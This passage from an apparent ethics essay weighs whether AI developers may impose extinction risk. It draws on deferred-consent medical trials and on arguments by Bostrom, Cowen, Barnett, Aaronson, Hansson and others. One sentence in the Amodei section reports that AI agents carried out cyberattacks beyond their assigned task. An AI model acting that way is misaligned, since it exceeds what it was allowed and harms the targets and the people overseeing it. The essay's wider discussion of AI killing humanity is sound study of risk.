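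Chwang gives emergency research as an example of what subsequent consent could justify. It is unclear that a patient's later consent justifies enrolling her, even though this looks like an ideal case because she hasn't refused and nobody could have asked her. By the time she can answer, she has already received the treatment. Critics quoted in *How experience makes a difference* point out that she can then agree only to stay in the study or to let researchers use the data they have collected. An ethics board approved the procedure before the trial began, and if the enrolment was permissible, that approval and the emergency seem to explain why. If she says no, the researchers may have to stop and delete her data, but nobody concludes that they were wrong to enrol her.

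Patients and relatives seem fairly tolerant of deferred consent. *Deferred Consent in an Acute Stroke Trial* describes a survey of patients and relatives involved in the ULTRA trial. About 34% of those who received the survey did not return it, but even if all of them had disapproved, a majority of the whole sample would have agreed with the procedure. For every 100 people who received the survey, about 66 replied and more than 50 must have approved, so the approval rate among those who replied was above 75%.

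However, the researchers did not survey patients who had declined to take part in future research or the relatives of patients who had died, and they acknowledge that these groups may have been more negative. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of those who replied had approved, which would be about 53 of every 100 people sent the survey. If six people from the omitted groups were added for every 100 surveyed, and all six objected, those who approved would be about 53 out of 106, no longer a majority.

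People also become less accepting as they perceive more risk. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, a systematic review of attitudes to the procedure, found this effect and found that it was stronger among current and former intensive care patients than among the general public. The reviewers suggest that people who have never been through intensive care find it hard to imagine the risk. A survey about a low-risk trial may therefore be a poor guide to how people would view a 10% risk of death.

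The timing of the question also matters. *Informed consent in paediatric critical care research* quotes a mother whose child was in a malaria study. The staff talked to her the day after she arrived, once her child was feeling better, and she said she could not have listened before then. Waiting was considerate, and probably the only way to have a proper conversation. But a mother whose child is recovering already knows how things turned out. If outcome bias affects her as it did Baron and Hershey's students, she will judge the decision to enrol her child more kindly than a mother whose child got worse would.

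### Trials that leave out the dead

Some patients die before anyone can ask them. This is common in cardiac arrest research, where most patients don't survive the episode, according to *Ethical aspects of sudden cardiac arrest research using observational data*. Leaving out their data can badly distort the results, though it might seem respectful because they never agreed to take part.

Imagine a trial in which 200 patients receive either a new drug or the standard treatment. The drug saves nobody. It just kills patients sooner, before the researchers have had a chance to speak to them. Everyone the researchers do speak to gives consent:

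| | New drug | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients enrolled | 100 | 100 |
| Died before anyone could ask them | 30 | 10 |
| Died later, after consenting | 10 | 30 |
| Survived | 60 | 60 |
| Death rate among everyone enrolled | 40% | 40% |
| Death rate among those who consented | 14% (10 of 70) | 33% (30 of 90) |

If the researchers analysed only the people who had consented, they would report that the drug cut deaths by more than half. They could truthfully add that every patient they asked had agreed to take part.

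I made up these numbers, but the people who design real trials take the problem seriously. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, which accompanied a Dutch cardiac arrest trial called INCEPTION, explains that Dutch law waives consent for patients who die before they can be asked, and that researchers need to include these patients' data to avoid wrong conclusions. Many people interviewed in Malawi for *A Formative Qualitative Study on the Acceptability of Deferred Consent* agreed that the data should be included. One said that excluding everyone who had died would mean publishing false data.

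Refusals can distort the results too. In DUMAS, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for stroke, researchers must delete almost everything about a patient who refuses consent. According to the trial's protocol, *Dual thrombolytic therapy with mutant pro-urokinase and small bolus alteplase*, patients harmed by the treatment may be more likely to refuse, so deleting their records could hide a danger. The researchers therefore keep an anonymous safety register that records brain haemorrhages and deaths in hospital for every patient they enrol. If a patient dies before giving consent, they inform her representative and include her in all the analyses.

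This is a good way to handle AI outcomes that leave no one to say what they think. We had trouble deciding whether to treat extinction as an objection, as missing consent or not at all. The DUMAS researchers record a patient's death as an outcome that counts against the treatment, without having to guess what she would have said. Whether she would have consented is a separate question.

### What carries over to AI

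Compared with this evidence, the 95% approval in the running example looks optimistic, at least for adults who object to the risk now. They most resemble the patients whom doctors detained despite their protests. Approval among such patients was 63% across eleven countries after three months and 40% in England after a year. The highest figure for any country was 86%, among people who had all received care meant specifically for them. Most adults who object to AI risk also have the capacity to decide about it, so under Stone's theory nobody would be justified in overriding them in the first place.

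The approval of today's young children may be easier to predict. They haven't refused anything, and neither had the stroke patients in ULTRA, where most patients or their relatives seem to have accepted the procedure. A developer could also argue that a cure for cancer would please people more than a stay in a psychiatric ward. Both points suggest that the approval figure could be higher than Priebe's. But people in the stroke trial were asked about a procedure that let researchers study an urgent treatment, while the developer would be asking about a gamble with everyone's lives.

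Psychiatrists can also use earlier patients' answers to improve their predictions. If 40% of last year's patients approved, a psychiatrist has some idea of what this year's will say, and she can look for the kinds of patient who tend to approve. Even so, she would have been badly wrong if she had used the Italian results to predict the Swedish ones. The developer is predicting what people will say who grow up in a world that doesn't exist yet, and has no earlier group to compare them with.

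The method of bounds helps less with extinction than it may seem to. In the running example, 85.5% of the outcomes contain approval and 10% contain silence, so the bounds are 85.5% and 95.5%. This range is narrow by the standards of psychiatric research because only 10% of the answers are missing. In the hospital studies, most missing people had moved, refused or been too ill to talk, and a researcher with enough time and money could have found out what many of them thought. No follow-up would be possible after an extinction, and the deaths would matter far more than the missing answers.

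Even perfect predictions would not settle whether the developer may act. Psychiatrists who knew which patients would later approve of their admission would still need another reason, such as the danger a patient is in, to detain someone who is refusing today. In emergency research, too, an independent board has to weigh the risks before the first patient arrives. A patient who wakes up can leave the trial, but a child who grows up after the developer's decision has no comparable way to withdraw.

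## Judging the arguments made for accepting AI risk

The developer in the running example is invented, and it would be unfair to assume that real developers and their supporters reason the same way. We can test whether someone's argument relies on future gratitude by supposing that the survivors turn out to be indifferent or resentful, and asking how much weaker the argument becomes. The argument that AI will cure cancer would be just as strong, because the cures work equally well if nobody is grateful for them.

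At the start of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives his reasons for building AI. He believes it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. This is an argument from benefit, because an earlier cure would have been good for his father whether or not he ever thanked anyone for it.

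Several writers who want AI development to continue despite the risk make their case without predicting that anyone will be grateful. Refuting the claim that "they'll thank us" therefore doesn't refute these writers. Critics also shouldn't attribute that claim to a company without quoting the company making it.

### Cowen's printing press

The economist Tyler Cowen comes closest to making the appeal to approval in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He says that the printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps helped cause Europe's wars of religion. He still thinks that anyone redoing history would take the press "in a heartbeat". He is also glad that people went ahead with fire, and he concludes that we should go ahead with AI.

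Cowen describes how we feel about past risks and leaves readers to supply the step to AI. Presumably, the step is that we are glad earlier people went ahead without knowing where their inventions would lead, and later people will feel the same about us. This argument has some advantages over an ordinary forecast. It starts from a feeling we already have, which anyone can check. Cowen also compares having the printing press with not having it, much as Howard's test requires, and thinks we would have had more poverty and squalor without it.

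The argument does worse on the other questions. A person who would readily choose to have the printing press already knows how it turned out. Like the daughter whose father won at the slot machines, she is glad of a result, and we can't tell from this whether printers in 1450 should have accepted a 10% chance of killing everyone. They had no reason to think they were taking such a chance, which further weakens the comparison with AI. Being glad of the press also doesn't entitle us to waive the complaints of people who died in the wars of religion. And if Parfit is right about railways and cars, hardly any of us would exist without the press, so we would probably be glad of it even if the last five centuries had gone much worse.

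Humanity also survived fire, printing and fossil fuels. On Thomas's view, this record is only weak evidence about AI, because a printing press can't pursue a goal its owner never gave it.

Cowen puts more weight on two other claims. The first is that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, so we should be agnostic and regard every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. The second is that it is much easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated society will hold together, so people who argue about AI for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism. This second claim is a fair warning about vivid stories. But if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee that 95% of the people living in 2080 will approve of them, so Cowen's agnosticism counts against the appeal to later approval at least as much as it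 counts against predictions of doom.

The argument may also prove less about doom than he thinks. One objection, in the discussion of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, is that people can often predict an immediate danger without knowing the long-term effects. An engineer can tell that a nuclear power plant design might melt down, even if she can't predict how nuclear power will affect society over the next century.

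Cowen's other claim is that we can't keep things as they are. He imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely, and replies that we are going to face that uncertainty anyway. Americans have lived through a long period of safety and slow technological change, and he thinks it is ending. He argues that if they hold back from AI, they will get the upheaval without the benefits, and perhaps a Chinese version of the technology as well. This argument rightly focuses on what would happen if we waited, and it doesn't depend on how later people will feel. But even if major change is unavoidable, we may be able to choose how fast it happens.

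### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper on the anthropic shadow, has made the most detailed case for accepting AI risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than any human) to a risky heart operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some radical change everyone now alive will die within a century or so.

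He adopts a *person-affecting* view, which here means that he counts only the interests of people who already exist. In his first model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which he gets by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy when

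(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years, as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes clear by varying the assumptions:

| Years left after a successful launch | Quality of life compared with now | Risk below which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | The same | 97.1% |
| 1,400 | Twice as good | 98.6% |
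| 60 | The same | 33.3% |
| 60 | Twice as good | 66.7% |

A smaller gain is enough in the running example. With a 10% risk, launching breaks even when success gives people 40 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 44.4 years instead of 40. A developer who could expect AI to add five healthy years to the average life would therefore pass the test. The bypass patient also hoped to gain five years, from an operation with an 8% risk.

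Bostrom claims only that a launch with a 97% risk would raise average life expectancy, not that the risk would be acceptable. In a note, he says that *x* could also be the fraction of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would think that this made the launch permissible, so a rise in the average can't be enough by itself to justify one.

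### How long to wait

"Now or never" is also an odd choice to offer, because the developer could wait until the system is safer. Bostrom's second model allows for this. Suppose that the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and that safety research removes a fraction *g* of what remains each year. If the launch comes after *t* years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

40 × (1 − e<sup>−*t*/40</sup>) + e<sup>−*t*/40</sup> × (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *g*)<sup>*t*</sup>) × 1,400

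The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive when it happens, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date is the *t* that makes the total largest. The table gives some of Bostrom's results, with a column for the running example calculated from his formula:

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | 5% risk at the start | 10% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
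|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1 year | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow research makes waiting nearly pointless, and very fast research soon finishes the job, so the longest waits mostly lie in between.

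The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that one in forty people die each year. Among 8 billion people, that means about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to only 62 million. The world's population is fairly young, so most of its deaths are still decades away. With a 10% risk at the start, launching at once is best in the model unless research removes at least 20% of the risk each year. If we use 62 million deaths for the first year instead, that threshold drops to about 6%. A developer with a 10% risk and moderately good safety research should then wait, even if it cares only about how long people alive today will live.

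Bostrom also tests other assumptions. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it, the best delay with a 20% risk and 10% progress grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. If people also care less about their thousandth year than about their fiftieth, the best delay is about a year. He thinks most people do feel this way, since few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it.

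In Bostrom's more elaborate models, most of the useful safety work happens after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, but before they deploy it widely. Researchers can then study the actual system, and perhaps use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is ready now and carries a 20% risk. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next twelve, and much more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, which is about when the risk stops falling quickly. Bostrom also considers a developer that doesn't know the risk but can run imperfect tests. It does better with a rule for responding to the results than with a fixed deployment date. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry towards AGI and be ready to pause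 before they deploy it.

### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He leaves out future generations and assumes that somebody can choose the launch date. In practice, a pause could go wrong in many ways, such as by coming too early and making people unwilling to try again, pushing research into secret military programmes, or never ending. He finds a pause most attractive when a leading company uses up part of its lead to make it, because that kind of pause ends by itself when rivals catch up.

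His averages also hide a conflict between old and young, which he discusses at some length. People who are old or seriously ill have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young can wait with little risk of dying first. If the four-year-old in the running example is healthy and lives in a rich country, her chance of dying in the next ten years is probably below 0.7%, which is ten times Bostrom's annual figure for a young adult. If ten years of research cut the risk from AI only from 10% to 9%, her chance of living to see a good outcome would still rise from 90% to at least 90.4%. Her great-grandmother might have an even chance of living another ten years, in which case her chance of seeing a good outcome would fall from 90% to about 45%.

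The surgery comparison fits the great-grandmother much better than the child. It also leaves out the question of consent, since Bostrom's heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation.

In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström calls it abhorrent to argue for speeding up AI in present circumstances. But he can't answer Bostrom by showing that later approval is worthless, because Bostrom's totals don't depend on approval. They would be the same if every survivor lived for 1,400 years and condemned the developer throughout.

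### Barnett and Decker

Many effective altruists argue that extinction would wipe out nearly all the value of the future, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay in developing AI. Matthew Barnett, another critic of delay, replies that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would have this effect, but that AI would not obviously do so. If AI systems killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation of their own, the future could still contain a great deal of value. He concludes that people who make the argument are usually relying, without saying so, on a preference for the human species.

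This depends on whether such systems would be conscious and have lives worth living. Barnett thinks our uncertainty about this could count for or against the value of AI lives, and that nobody should assume they would be worth less than human ones. Others answer that an AI civilisation probably wouldn't care about the things we think make life valuable. Barnett values the lives the systems would lead, and doesn't suggest that their approval could excuse anyone for killing us.

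He also agrees that extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed. His case about what is best for people alive today is close to Bostrom's. Citing the economist Chad Jones, he points out that a long delay would deprive many of them of treatments that could extend their lives. He thinks speed is the sensible personal choice for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%, and he accepts that delay would be rational for someone who thinks extinction very likely. However, someone who puts the risk at 10% might still gain from a two-year wait that halved it, so the choice also depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk.

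Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that extinction only changes when we die, since we are all going to die anyway. He doesn't think the dead can mind being dead. He also points out that we impose small risks of death on one another whenever we drive, so imposing such risks can't always be wrong, and the argument has to depend on the numbers.

That last point is a good one. But if the timing of people's deaths hardly matters, it is hard to see why a delay that lets them die of old age should matter much either. One reader of the essay made the related point that if only living people count, changing when they die matters a great deal.

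Decker appeals to the preferences of people now alive rather than to later gratitude. He believes they would all accept some risk of death for a chance of immortality. He grants that the people who would be born in a world without AGI would refuse, but he thinks it makes little sense to consult them because such choices change who is born, as Parfit also argued. His argument therefore relies on a guess about what people would say today, which a poll could check, at least for adults. It seems very unlikely that all of them would say yes, and much would depend on the size of the risk, which Decker leaves open.

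### Eighty million expected deaths

The disagreement about delay is partly about numbers, and a rough sum is possible. Among 8 billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths. Some 62 million people die each year from all causes, and AI might prevent some of those deaths. The table shows how long a delay would have to last before it cost as many lives as the added risk:

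| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Deaths prevented each year | Delay equal to one point of risk | Delay equal to ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| Half | 31 million | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| A quarter | 15.5 million | 5.2 years | 52 years |
| A tenth | 6.2 million | 13 years | 129 years |

The first row assumes that AI would prevent every death in the world from the day of its release, which is the assumption most favorable to the developer. Even then, a two-year delay would lead to 124 million deaths, about as many as would be expected from 1.6 percentage points of risk. If the developer could use the two years to reduce the risk from 10% to 8%, waiting would save more lives than it lost, but if the risk stayed at 10%, waiting would only add deaths.

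The sum leaves out a good deal:

- **Age.** It counts a death at 90 and a death at four as equal. If AI could cure diseases but not ageing, many of those it saved would gain only a few years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. If it could stop ageing, the 90-year-old would have as much to lose as the child.
- **Time.** New treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world, as Bostrom notes. In the first years after a launch, AI might save rather few people.
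- **Other events.** AI might have prevented a war or pandemic that breaks out during the delay, or helped to cause it, and a rival might launch an equally dangerous system in the meantime.
- **Later generations.** Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. If they count, one point of risk costs 100 trillion lives, and a delay of a few years is trivial by comparison. Häggström sees some merit in this reasoning but has come to think of it as an impractical detour, since the danger to people alive now is reason enough to act.

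The sum also gives a death from cancer during a delay the same weight as a death from AI, although the developer would have caused only the second. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and anyone who agrees will require a larger benefit than the table suggests before accepting the risk.

### Aaronson's 2%

Some people name a risk they would accept. The best-known example is Aaronson's *Faust parameter*, though he originally attached it to a different bargain. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he recalls defining it as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He had said it might be as high as 0.02, which some readers mistook for his estimate of the danger from AI.

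Aaronson then estimated the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and this also came to about 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and on balance he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He didn't claim much precision. In *On being wrong about AI*, he jokes that he got the figure by taking the geometric mean of what his more worried friends might consider sane (about 50%) and what all his other friends might (about 0.1%), which does come to about 2.2%.

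Häggström treats the Faust parameter as a general limit on acceptable risk. Besides warning about repeated releases, he points out that if GPT-5 had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, it would kill 8,000 people on average, which he calls a lot of corpses for a single product. He doesn't treat this as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large harms. He also accepts that some risks are too small to worry about, since even crossing a street must have some minute chance of starting a global catastrophe. He won't name his own limit, but says it is far below the current risk. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

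Aaronson is a living adult who stated in advance what risk to himself he would accept. His figure is therefore much better evidence of consent than a forecast of gratitude, but only of his own consent. At 2%, the bargain would mean 160 million expected deaths among people who may not care about his questions, including children too young to consent.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Since September 2026, Anthropic co-founder Amodei has said that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, though he still expects enormous benefits from AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his two main reasons are that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He proposed placing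 outside evaluators inside AI companies, then getting companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and finally getting governments worldwide to do so. Sam Altman said he agreed about the need to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By the calculation above, the benefit of a two-year delay would justify the deaths it allowed if it cut the risk of extinction by 1.6 percentage points. The required reduction would be smaller if AI would prevent only some deaths. So a person can take deaths from disease as seriously as Amodei does and still want AI to arrive later.

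In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of developers and governments. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the developer in the running example partly controls the 10% risk, and a good argument for going ahead should give it a reason to lower that risk. Bostrom's argument does this, since a lower risk raises everyone's life expectancy, but a forecast that 95% of survivors will be glad does not, because they would be just as glad to have survived a larger risk.

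Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as saying that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

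Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. Since the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

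## A test that asks for a justification in every outcome

Someone who relies on later approval looks back on the decision only from the future in which the AI turned out well. In *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), Hansson proposes looking back from the bad futures too, an idea he returned to in his 2013 book *The Ethics of Risk*. His basic rule is to choose an option that you could defend whatever happened afterwards.

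Hansson was dissatisfied with standard risk analysis, which weights harms and benefits by their probabilities and adds them up. By that method, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people is exactly as bad as killing one person for certain. He points out that after a serious accident, companies hardly ever defend it as an acceptable part of a policy that was beneficial on average. They admit they should have done more, or they blame someone else. This is suggestive, though legal advice may partly explain it. Public health officials, however, do sometimes defend a vaccine that has harmed a few people by pointing to the many it saved.

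### The procedure

Hansson's method, *hypothetical retrospection*, has roughly five steps:

1. List the options.
2. For each option, list the main ways in which things could turn out.
3. Imagine looking back at the decision from a later time in each of these outcomes.
4. Judge the decision from there, using your present moral values and only what you knew when you made it.
5. Choose an option that you can defend from all of these viewpoints.

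Nobody can examine every possible future, so Hansson suggests searching for the ones in which each option would be hardest to defend.

Step 4 makes the method different from predicting regret. If you decline to invest your savings in a risky company and it booms, you may regret your decision and still think it was right. In another of Hansson's examples, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building but not sprinklers, which are much better. If there is never a fire, he can still defend the alarm, because there might have been one. If there is a fire, he may wish he had bought the sprinklers, but he can reply that a fire was unlikely and that paying for them would have ruled out other investments. Whether or not there is a fire, he can justify his decision by what might have happened instead.

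Hansson sees no reason to apply moral values that you expect to acquire but don't yet hold. The test therefore doesn't count the admiration of future people, so a developer can't strengthen its case by creating a world whose inhabitants will admire it.

The viewpoints also have to be comparable. Suppose you can have €10,000 in a month or a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of winning €30,000 in a year. Looking back after a month would leave out the ticket's possible winnings, so Hansson would look back after a year. Similarly, it would be a mistake to judge an AI launch by the cures it had produced after two years if the catastrophe might come in the fifth.

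### Going ahead and waiting

Suppose that, in the running example, waiting means holding the system back for ten years while researchers try to make it safer. The hardest questions would then be something like these:

| Option | Outcome | What the developer would have to answer | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | The AI turns out well | Why did you risk my life when I was four? | The benefits were likely and very large |
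| Go ahead | Everyone dies | Why did you take a 10% risk of this when you could have waited? | There was a 90% chance of success |
| Wait | The AI turns out well, but a boy dies of leukaemia in the fourth year | Why did you hold back a system that would have saved him? | It might have killed him and everyone else, and research was making it safer |
| Wait | A rival launches a similar system and everyone dies | Why did you leave it to someone less careful? | This seemed unlikely, and we tried to prevent it |

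The first row isn't much easier than the second, because the developer can't cite its success and has to defend the same 10% risk in both. In the second, it also could hardly claim that it didn't know about the risk. According to Häggström, Altman spoke repeatedly in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, and Amodei put the risk at 10% to 25%.

The boy's death is a serious objection to waiting. He would have been much safer if the developer had gone ahead, so the developer can't tell his mother that the delay was for his own good. It has to say that it could not treat him without endangering everyone else, as a hospital might if a drug gave off poisonous fumes. That answer seems defensible if researchers used the ten years well, and much less so if the system sat untouched. The developer could give his mother a better answer if it had meanwhile used safer, narrower AI to look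 for leukaemia treatments. Working out these justifications can therefore lead to better options than simply going ahead or waiting.

Sometimes no option will be fully defensible in every outcome. Hansson then recommends the one whose hardest case is the least indefensible. If *f*(*o*, *v*) is the degree to which option *o* violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint *v*, we choose the option with the smallest value of

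max<sub>*v*</sub> *f*(*o*, *v*)

Suppose each option gets a score for how hard it is to defend in each outcome, with higher scores being harder to defend. With invented numbers, going ahead scores 6 in the good outcome and 9 in extinction, while waiting scores 4 for the boy's death and 5 if a rival causes extinction. The worst score is 9 for going ahead and 5 for waiting, so the developer should wait. The scores depend partly on the odds. If *p* were one in a billion, extinction would be just as terrible, but going ahead might score only 1.

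### Looking back when nobody is left

Hansson says in a footnote that if the person who made the decision is no longer around to reason about it, we can imagine an evaluator with the same moral standards. The evaluator is only an aid to thinking, so it doesn't matter that nobody like her would exist after an extinction. We also don't have to guess how the dead would have voted, or decide whether their silence counts as an objection, because their deaths are part of what the developer has to justify.

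Hansson considers the objection that imagining ourselves in the future and looking back on a decision adds nothing, since our information and values stay the same. He replies that hindsight makes the consequences concrete and so can change our minds. The objection would hold for a perfectly consistent judge, who would reach the same verdict on a gamble from every outcome. But most of us tend to picture the future we hope for, and imagining the others seems a useful correction.

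The test could also make us too cautious. If outcome bias affects imagined results as well as real ones, someone who pictures an empty Earth may condemn even a one-in-a-billion risk of it. The best protection is probably to imagine just as vividly the people whom caution would harm, including the boy with leukaemia.

### Acts that may leave a victim

The method allows some acts that might harm someone. Hansson thinks that each of us has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right. If they couldn't, nobody would be allowed to drive through a town or light a fire at home.

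Hansson justifies most everyday risks by reciprocity. You may endanger me by driving because I may endanger you in the same way, and we both benefit. The risks we exchange can also differ, so a person without a car might put up with traffic in exchange for burning wood in a smoky stove. Hansson thinks we may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a wider practice of sharing risks and benefits that works to her advantage. If a careful driver kills a pedestrian, we can tell the pedestrian's family that she also benefited from the arrangement.

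A developer might say the same about AI, since everyone could share in the cures, but Hansson compares realistic alternatives. I can't realistically have road traffic in which only I may drive, whereas there may well be a future in which the four-year-old gets the benefits of AI ten years later and at a lower risk. Compared with that future, going ahead now doesn't work to her advantage. The developer's case would be stronger if a rival were certain to launch the same system within months.

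The developer might also appeal to uncertainty, which Hansson thinks usually gives people more freedom to choose. A man buying his wife a theatre ticket should pick the play she would prefer, but if he has little idea which one that is, he may pick his own favourite. Nobody knows the real risk from AI, so perhaps developers have similar freedom. However, a wrong choice about AI could kill people, and anyone who doubts the 10% should doubt the 90% just as much. A developer that can reduce its uncertainty by waiting also has less excuse for going ahead now.

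### What counts as a defence?

Hansson says that his method is a framework for argument and not a complete moral theory. Rawls's theory of justice combines a thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of their society, with a set of principles of justice. Hansson's method corresponds only to the thought experiment.

So people with different values can follow the steps correctly and disagree. Someone who cares only about average life expectancy could look back from an empty Earth and defend the launch with calculations like Bostrom's. Someone who thinks that nobody may risk a child's life for profit would condemn it even after a good outcome. This is a limitation, particularly if the developer judges itself, because the imaginary evaluator then shares the developer's standards. But an outsider can apply the test with her own values, and anyone who wants to go ahead must at least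 say what would justify a launch that killed everyone, which they wouldn't have to do if they were only predicting that survivors will be grateful.

### Prospects beforehand or complaints afterwards?

In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick instead judges risks by what each person can expect before anyone knows the result. Rüger (2018) explains and then criticises his argument in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. *Contractualism*, a theory most associated with T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right if we can justify it to each person individually. Under this theory, small complaints can't together outweigh a large one, so we should save Ann from a fatal illness rather than prevent any number of headaches.

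In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. A safe vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. A riskier vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying, so we should expect about 1,000 deaths. If we judge the vaccines by the complaints children would have afterwards, the safe one is better, because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one who can't use a leg.

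Frick prefers the riskier vaccine. Suppose full health is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The safe vaccine gives her 8, and the riskier one gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average. The same is true of every other child, so if Ann dies, we can say we did what was best for her given what we knew.

Hansson's paper appeared eight years earlier, but it suggests a reply. Since Hansson also judges decisions by what people knew at the time, he could give Ann's parents the same defence, and his method would probably permit the riskier vaccine. But he wouldn't decide by a person's odds alone. He also wants to know who created the risk, who benefits, and whether the people exposed to it agreed.

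Rüger objects that on Frick's view, whether we should save someone's life can depend on whether we know who would die. Suppose a villain puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, Zeta, who is inside, will die. If he shoots at the other 25, which are stronger, the people inside will survive with a slight disfigurement. A contractualist would save Zeta. But now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the ordinary one. If death is worth 0, disfigurement 9.5 and escaping unharmed 10, each hostage can expect 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should now sacrifice whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should change what you ought to do.

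The 10% in the running example might be due entirely to our ignorance, as the risk from the Trinity test was. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's complaints only for objective risk, not for our ignorance. If the system was always going to kill the four-year-old, her complaint would presumably keep its full strength.

Frick's view also has trouble when people's interests conflict before the outcome is known. A healthy child may be better off if the developer waits, while a woman who will die of cancer within a year is better off if the developer goes ahead. Frick would satisfy the strongest individual claim. He would rescue Jones, a trapped miner who will otherwise die, rather than spend the money on reducing 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, though that would save two lives on average. By the same reasoning, the woman's claim to escape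 a nearly certain death outweighs anyone's claim to avoid a 10% risk, so the developer should go ahead despite 800 million expected deaths.

Frick would presumably reject this conclusion. He grants that his view goes too far if there are 1,000 other miners, and that the total loss of life should then count as well. The developer would also create the danger, whereas the miners' rescuers would only leave one in place.

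If we look only at each person's prospects, we also can't tell a terrible disaster from the end of the human race. Each person has a 10% chance of being killed whether an AI system is certain to kill a random tenth of humanity or has a 10% chance of killing everyone. We would notice the difference immediately if we looked back from each outcome.

### Individual vetoes and elections

Both approaches use imagined justifications, but adults alive today can speak for themselves. Giving each of them a veto would stop almost any large project, since even if only one person in a million refused, that would be 8,000 people out of 8 billion. Häggström worries that such vetoes would halt technological progress, which has created so much wealth.

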